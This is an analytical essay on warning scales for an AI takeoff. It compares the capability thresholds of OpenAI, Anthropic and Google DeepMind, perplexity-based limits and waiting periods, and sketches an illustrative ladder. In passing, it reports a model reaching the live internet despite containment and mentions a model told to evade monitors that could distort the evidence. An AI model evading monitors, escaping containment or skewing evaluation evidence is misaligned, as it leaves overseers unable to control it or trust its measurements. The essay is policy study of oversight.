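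OpenAI then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and testing the system with further simulated attacks. It would not continue training the affected model and planned a new run instead. The pause ended on 1 October.

OpenAI attributed the pause to a false assumption in its *safety case*, a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company: "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet." The problem was with OpenAI's containment of the model. OpenAI did not announce a new capability level with the pause, and its explanation didn't depend on one.

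So the estimate of the risk could go up while the estimate of the hazard stayed the same. A scale of model ability can't show this. OpenAI also couldn't have used the cyber scale to signal alarm, because Astra was already at Critical, the highest level. It could still stop work, because that didn't require a new level. If OpenAI had been able to pause only when a model crossed a threshold, the training would have continued.

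OpenAI has since added rules that don't depend on High or Critical. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It conceded that this documentation could not yet be as rigorous as that in aviation or nuclear power. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, by November frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A model now undergoes a review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before release.

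OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework, which in May 2026 it called "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework by August because most of it dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. In November OpenAI was still grading its models High and Critical.

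### Google DeepMind's Critical Capability Levels

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, each is a level of ability at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. The company also sets lower "alert thresholds" for its tests, to give itself time to prepare before a model reaches the level. A model that reaches a level needs stronger security and a review of its safety case before release.

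The framework has two levels for automated research. A model reaches one if people have used it to accelerate AI progress substantially beyond historical rates. It reaches the other if it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers trying to improve AI, at about the same cost, even if nobody has used it to do so. For both levels, DeepMind extended its safety reviews to large-scale use inside the company, since a model that speeds up research could be dangerous even if it is never sold.

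### The four tests

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the estimate | Capability Threshold | High or Critical | Critical Capability Level |
| Who decides | Company leaders, with some outside review | Company leaders, on advice from an internal group | The company's own governance bodies |
| What follows | Safeguards and published Risk Reports | Safeguards before release, or during development at Critical | Stronger security and a safety case review |
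| Top threshold for automated research | AI capabilities improve twice as fast | Full automation, or a new generation in a fifth of the time | Full automation of any AI research team's work |

All three companies' thresholds count as estimates on the question about error, because a company that has overrated a model's abilities should correct the finding. Preparations don't change the estimate either. OpenAI rightly kept Astra at Critical after strengthening its defences.

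The question about two bodies is harder to apply, because the companies use different definitions. If AI progress were running at three times its former pace, it would have crossed Anthropic's threshold, but a model would not yet be Critical by OpenAI's test of speed. Neither company would be wrong, but a government that compared the labels would conclude that one was further ahead than the other. Anthropic also measures against the pace of 2018 to 2024, while OpenAI measures against 2024 alone.

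Who holds authority is the least informative distinction here, since in each company the same leaders are responsible for both the finding and the response. In principle this should make estimates of danger too low, because a finding can delay a product. But in the two best-documented cases, Anthropic in May 2025 and OpenAI in August 2026 took precautions when they could no longer rule out a danger. However, outsiders mostly hear about the cases that companies choose to announce, and cannot easily count the times a company decided too readily that a model was below the threshold.

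Acting on "cannot rule out" means applying safeguards unless developers can show that a model is below the threshold. This makes sense when the harm could be enormous and the safeguards are affordable. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring takes about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model use it monitors. But as models improve, developers may be unable to rule out any of the lower thresholds for any new model. The phrase would then apply to everything, as the yellow alert did in the United States, and would no longer distinguish a slightly worrying model from a very dangerous one.

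Intelligence agencies avoid this all-or-nothing question with a method called "indications and warning". Analysts list in advance the signs they would expect before an attack, then track which have appeared. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposed a version for AI in February 2026. This kind of method produces a threat estimate, and someone other than the analysts still has to choose the response.

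## Which kind of ladder suits an AI takeoff

Nobody has seen an AI takeoff, so there are no past cases for calibrating a ladder's thresholds, whereas volcanologists can compare a restless volcano with hundreds of past eruptions. The companies that measure the danger would also pay for much of the response. Once AI progress clearly begins to accelerate itself, governments may have only months to act. Precautions also cost some organisations far more than others, and a rival company or country may mistake them for an attempt to get ahead.

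### Scales that come close

AI companies' thresholds for automated research are the closest thing to a takeoff ladder now in use. They link an estimate of acceleration to a response, but each covers only one company, and that company does its own assessment.

OpenAI also has two research milestones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first, an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Although OpenAI is working toward these milestones, whether it has reached them is a question of fact, so they work as a short threat-estimate scale. Neither is tied to a particular safeguard.

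*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) grades the response to AI systems already operating outside human control. Class 0 measures disrupt at most one data centre. Class 1 calls for restrictions on networks or computing clusters, and class 2 for a widespread shutdown of critical infrastructure such as power, which would probably harm billions of people. This is a combined scale, because each class is defined by the response the incident merits. It covers a disaster that might follow a takeoff, but not how to detect that disaster.

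*AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) addresses the takeoff more directly. In its scenario, one generation of AI makes a company's research two to three times faster, and the next makes it ten times faster. Officials have heard of an intelligence explosion but don't treat it as a priority, and worried employees don't know whom to contact. The paper recommends that the American government write preparedness plans, with "triggers" for activating them, and rehearse the plans in drills. It leaves the choice of triggers to later work.

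### What agents finish on their own

OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help in October 2026, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. These figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

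This is good evidence that agents can do more research work alone than they could seven months earlier, but weaker evidence about the speed of research. The hours are estimates of how long a person would need, and researchers choose which tasks to hand over. The figures overstate the improvement if researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, and understate it if they have begun handing over more ambitious ones. Success rates ranged from 79 per cent for monitoring training runs to 25 per cent for writing the code that serves models.

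Suppose, generously, that agents did 46 per cent of all research work and that checking it took no time. The other 54 per cent would take as long as before, so research would go 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. To reach five times the old speed, the pace in OpenAI's Critical threshold, agents would have to do 80 per cent of the work. This calculation leaves out useful experiments that nobody would have run without agents, but also time spent waiting for computers. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because the tasks that are hardest to automate take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

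### A break in the trend

A language model first learns by *pretraining*, in which it predicts the next piece of text, called a token, over and over. If the model gave probability *p*₁ to the first token that actually appeared, *p*₂ to the second and so on, its loss over *N* tokens is

loss = −(log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) / *N*.

When the loss is measured with natural logarithms, *perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

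In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. If the loss is measured in natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2 per cent a year in the first period and about 14 per cent a year in the second.

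Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's sample is small and that the company changed how it divides text into tokens partway through the series. Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but thinks it is possible.

Even if the break is real, it doesn't show that AI caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once. gw doesn't claim to know that this happened, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat". OpenAI's data fit this account fairly well. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar loss, although they came out almost three years apart.

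Two broader capability indices did not speed up when OpenAI's perplexity broke its trend. In a note of 5 December, METR tentatively attributed the difference to how well models use extra output tokens, which varies between models, according to the Swedish news site Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

According to the research group Epoch AI, the best score on its capability index began rising 90 per cent faster in April 2024, at about the time that companies introduced reasoning models. But OpenAI's pretraining loss kept to its slow trend. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread opened in 2024, that OpenAI and Anthropic each doubled their pace once, OpenAI in 2024 and Anthropic in late 2025. Many people credit coding agents for Anthropic's speedup, but nostalgebraist suspects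 that it was the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made earlier.

An alarm set to trigger whenever either trend became 50 per cent steeper would have gone off in 2024 and again in 2026. One that required both trends to steepen together would not have gone off either time. The 2024 alarm looks false in hindsight, but nobody can yet test whether the stricter rule would catch a real takeoff.

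In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) separates the question of how soon AI will automate AI research from whether progress would then keep accelerating even without more computing power. He thinks AI labour has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, which rules out the strictest views about bottlenecks. But a shortage of computing power could still hold progress back later, and he considers an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable". OpenAI's task figures bear mainly on the first question. A scale that combined the two questions would keep rising as AI took over more research, even if the feedback was too weak to sustain a takeoff.

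### Evidence that companies hold

Much of the best evidence isn't public. METR had extensive access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

This reason is plausible, and it would apply to any takeoff ladder, since evidence of how a company sped up its research can help a competitor do the same. The public would have to trust evaluators who had seen more than they could report. Even those evaluators could disagree, because METR found that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are also becoming harder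 to assess.

The alternative is to let the companies judge for themselves. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slower pace, but Karpf (2026) objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position might understate acceleration to avoid a restriction, or exaggerate it to get one that kept competitors from catching up.

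### Turning a measurement into a limit

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the loss data as part of a proposal for developers to agree on "common limits" based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how smart superintelligence may become, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Altman said the limits could rise with confidence in safety measures and "as human capabilities grow" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

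A limit on perplexity links a posture (the limit) to an estimate (the model's perplexity), which changes what a developer wants the measurement to show. A company advertising its research would want its perplexity to look low, but a company close to the limit would want it to look high.

Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, publishing the company's own loss curve and offering to work on shared measures. But Kaplan argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It doesn't measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining, so a limit would give companies a reason to do more reinforcement learning. That gain can be large. OpenAI's own GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives their capability scores as 127 and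 149.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) argue in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could also game such a limit. For example, a developer could build a very capable model that never used the letter Z. The model would give every Z a probability of zero, and because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test would make its perplexity infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once. But a developer might also change how it divides text into tokens, or train a model to predict several tokens at a time. Either change could raise the measured perplexity, and the developer might have legitimate reasons for both.

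Developers could also keep discovering better training methods while obeying the limit, then use them all at once if the limit later rose or one company broke it. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal because it would gain time and could be improved. They want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and note that Pachocki hasn't named one.

A restriction can miss its target even when nobody is gaming it. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI limited work on Astra to more secure computers. Over the following week, its reinforcement learning teams used 59 per cent less computing power for Astra-class models. The researchers found other work for the machines, and use for other models rose by 17 per cent. This made up for about 85 per cent of the drop, so total use hardly changed. A limit on perplexity could move effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning in the same way.

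Perplexity is therefore more useful as evidence than as the sole trigger for a restriction. Pachocki's proposal already allows for "other measurements", so he and Kaplan may disagree more about how much should depend on perplexity than about the measure itself.

### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that a law on frontier AI companies include a speed limit, under which a company would have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one. This rule wouldn't require anyone to detect a takeoff. Amodei proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has voluntarily adopted one of 14 days (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

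The wait is a preparedness posture that applies to each new model, whatever the current estimate of the danger. One advantage is that a fixed wait slows fast progress more than slow progress. If a new generation of AI normally takes a year and a takeoff cuts this to 73 days, the same wait increases the time per generation by five times as large a percentage during the takeoff.

| Wait | Added to a one-year generation | Added to a 73-day generation |
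|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4% | 19% |
| 60 days | 16% | 82% |
| 90 days | 25% | 123% |

These are the largest delays the wait itself could cause, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during the wait. But the table shows that a 90-day wait could more than double the length of a generation during a takeoff, even if nobody had noticed it had begun.

The wait still depends on a measurement, since someone has to decide when a model is "much stronger". A company could release a series of small improvements, each just too small to qualify. The waiting period would also end on schedule even if evaluators had found something alarming. Amodei's other principles partly cover this. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them as risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies with employee-like access, and measures to pace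 the frontier.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks Amodei's plan relies too much on slowing down within the United States. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe will probably take many more years than the American lead over China allows, so the United States will need an international agreement. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and warns against letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first.

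Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. Amodei said the delay was not a response to a specific security incident. Anthropic could take this precaution without first announcing a finding of danger, as it did when it activated ASL-3.

### Comparing four designs

A takeoff ladder could contain only estimates or only postures. It could also link the two, either through a human decision or through triggers that start a response automatically.

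| | Estimate only | Posture only | Linked, with a human decision | Automatic triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No past cases | Analysts can correct a mistake cheaply | Officials can act without a forecast | Officials can allow for a doubtful estimate | A badly chosen threshold causes a costly response |
| Developers measure and pay | Less reason to distort the evidence | Developers may choose what suits them | Outsiders can judge, and officials decide | Strong reason to stay below the threshold |
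| Short lead time | Nobody has to act | Fast if someone gives the order | Slow unless there is a deadline | Fastest |
| Different costs of acting | Each body uses its own threshold | One order may not suit everyone | Each body can have its own posture | Hard to fit one rule to everyone |
| Rivals watching | News of progress may spur them on | They have to guess the reason | The estimate can explain the posture | Predictable if they know the rule |

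The best argument for an estimate alone is that analysts could raise the level, learn that they had misread the evidence and lower it again without having closed a laboratory. But developers would not have to do anything at any level. Tour operators kept taking people to Whakaari after its alert level went up, though they were also risking their own guides. If an AI company carried on after a similar warning, much of the risk would fall on people who had no say in the decision.

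A posture-only ladder lets officials act on a suspicion they can't prove, or on evidence they can't publish. But the public can't check whether their reason is good, and rivals might assume the worst. Suppose the American government ordered its leading AI companies to tighten security, stop publishing and recall staff from leave. The Chinese government could take this for the start of a crash programme, much as Soviet leaders misunderstood the 1973 alert. Halting training could reassure China, but only if outsiders could verify the halt.

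Automatic triggers are most attractive if a takeoff leaves no time for meetings. Gruetzemacher compares them to circuit breakers, such as the rules that halt stock trading during a crash. They work best when an accident is spreading too fast for people to follow and operators can quickly restore the system. Gruetzemacher generally rejects automatic action for the most drastic measures because a false alarm would do too much damage. There is also no record for estimating how often a takeoff trigger would give a false alarm.

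Linked scales with a human decision suit burdensome measures best. Evaluators can state how much they know, and officials can take precautions without distorting that statement. Waiting for a decision on every response would be too slow, but minor steps can be automatic. For example, a rise in level could require developers to share more data with evaluators the same day.

### An illustrative ladder

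The ladder below and all its numbers are invented to show how this could work. An independent panel with access to the companies' evidence sets the estimate level.

| Estimate level | What the panel has found |
|---|---|
| 1. Assisted | AI helps with research, and progress is on its earlier trend |
| 2. Off trend | At least one measure shows faster progress, but the cause is unclear |
| 3. AI-driven | Several measures show faster progress, and AI labour is probably the main cause |
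| 4. Self-accelerating | Progress keeps getting faster, mainly because better AI is doing more of the research |

The panel also publishes the probability of reaching level 4 within six months, which each organisation can compare with its own costs. Errors in the levels are easier to find because the levels describe the present.

There are three posture levels, called normal, ready and full. What the upper two require depends on who is responding.

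| | Ready | Full |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Tests its shutdown system and gives evaluators more access | Stops using its newest model to build the next |
| Government | Runs drills, drafts orders and staffs an emergency team | Orders developers to halt their largest training runs |
| Research group | Moves a few people to checking the evidence | Suspends its other projects to check the evidence |

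One spring, agents finish 60 per cent of half-day research tasks without help, up from 40 per cent six months earlier. Pretraining loss is falling faster than before, but broader capability indices are still following their earlier trend. The panel announces level 2 and estimates an 8 per cent probability of reaching level 4 within six months.

The cost-loss rule applies to each further step, using the step's extra cost and the extra loss it would prevent. Each organisation can measure both in its own units, because only their ratio matters.

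| | Getting ready: cost / loss prevented | Going to full: extra cost / extra loss prevented | Posture at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 4 / 40 = 10% | 24 / 60 = 40% | Normal |
| Government | 2 / 100 = 2% | 60 / 400 = 15% | Ready |
| Research group | 1 / 100 = 1% | 5 / 100 = 5% | Full |

All three accept the same estimate but choose different postures. The research group drops its other projects because a false alarm would only delay a few papers. The government prepares but doesn't yet stop anyone's training. The developer does nothing new because it would lose more just by preparing than it expects to save.

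Two months later the capability indices have also left their trend, and evaluators trace most of the change to work by AI agents. The panel announces level 3 and raises its probability estimate to 20 per cent. The government goes to full. If left to itself, the developer would only get ready, since its threshold for full is 40 per cent.

The developer read the evidence correctly but counted only its own losses. If stopping would also prevent 180 units of harm to other people, the right ratio is 24/240, or 10 per cent, and the developer should have stopped at 20 per cent. This is a reason to require a minimum response, like the one Italian towns must make to a flood alert. Level 2 could require every developer to be at "ready", and level 3 could require "full" unless the government decided otherwise.

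Lead time also changes the calculation. If the government needs three months to draft its orders, and the probability rises from 8 to 20 per cent in two, a government that waited for 15 per cent to start drafting would not have the orders ready by 20 per cent. In the example, it started drafting at level 2, when doing so still took few resources.

The 8 per cent is the weakest number, because no panel has a record of forecasting takeoffs. The panel could build a partial record by publishing forecasts that can be checked sooner, such as whether agents will finish half of all full-day tasks by December. Repeated failures would be a reason to trust the panel less, though good results wouldn't prove that it was right about a takeoff.

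### Delay and manipulation

Officials with the power to decide can also delay, for example by asking for another month of data. They have a reason to, because stopping a training run immediately hurts a few powerful companies, while the harm it might prevent is uncertain.

A deadline would make delay harder. In the illustrative ladder, the developer's full posture could begin seven days after the panel announced level 3, unless a named official refused in writing. The refusal could expire after 30 days, and the official would then have to defend it again with newer evidence. This default would be easier to justify than an automatic evacuation of Naples, since a company can start using a model again the day after the restriction ends. It would still be expensive if competitors abroad kept going, so the official should be able to refuse.

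Manipulation is a more serious problem for automatic triggers, but giving the decision to people doesn't remove it, because the panel and the minister would depend on the same evidence. People can also change an estimate to avoid what it would trigger, as American officials may have done in February 2003. A model might distort the evidence, as Astra could when OpenAI told it to evade the monitors.

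Evaluators could make manipulation harder by keeping their test questions secret and using measures that are hard to manipulate all at once, such as pretraining loss, success on research tasks and the time between generations. If one measure stayed flat while the others changed, the panel could ask why, whereas an automatic rule based on that measure alone would not be triggered. Wasil and colleagues also recommend embedded auditors, regular interviews with employees and a hotline, which could reveal problems that don't show up in the measurements.

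The panel should be separate from the government. It should not be able to order a halt, and the government should not be able to change the level. A developer could still lobby the government to let it keep training, but the panel's estimate would be on the public record.

Missing evidence needs its own rule. Gruetzemacher recommends that circuit breakers disconnect AI systems by default if the breakers are compromised. Similarly, a developer that stopped reporting or blocked the evaluators could be required to move to ready at once, and to full if it didn't restore access within a set time. The panel would base its estimate on the remaining evidence and announce that data were missing. The developer would then gain nothing by hiding a bad result, and nobody would mistake the precaution for a finding that a takeoff had begun.
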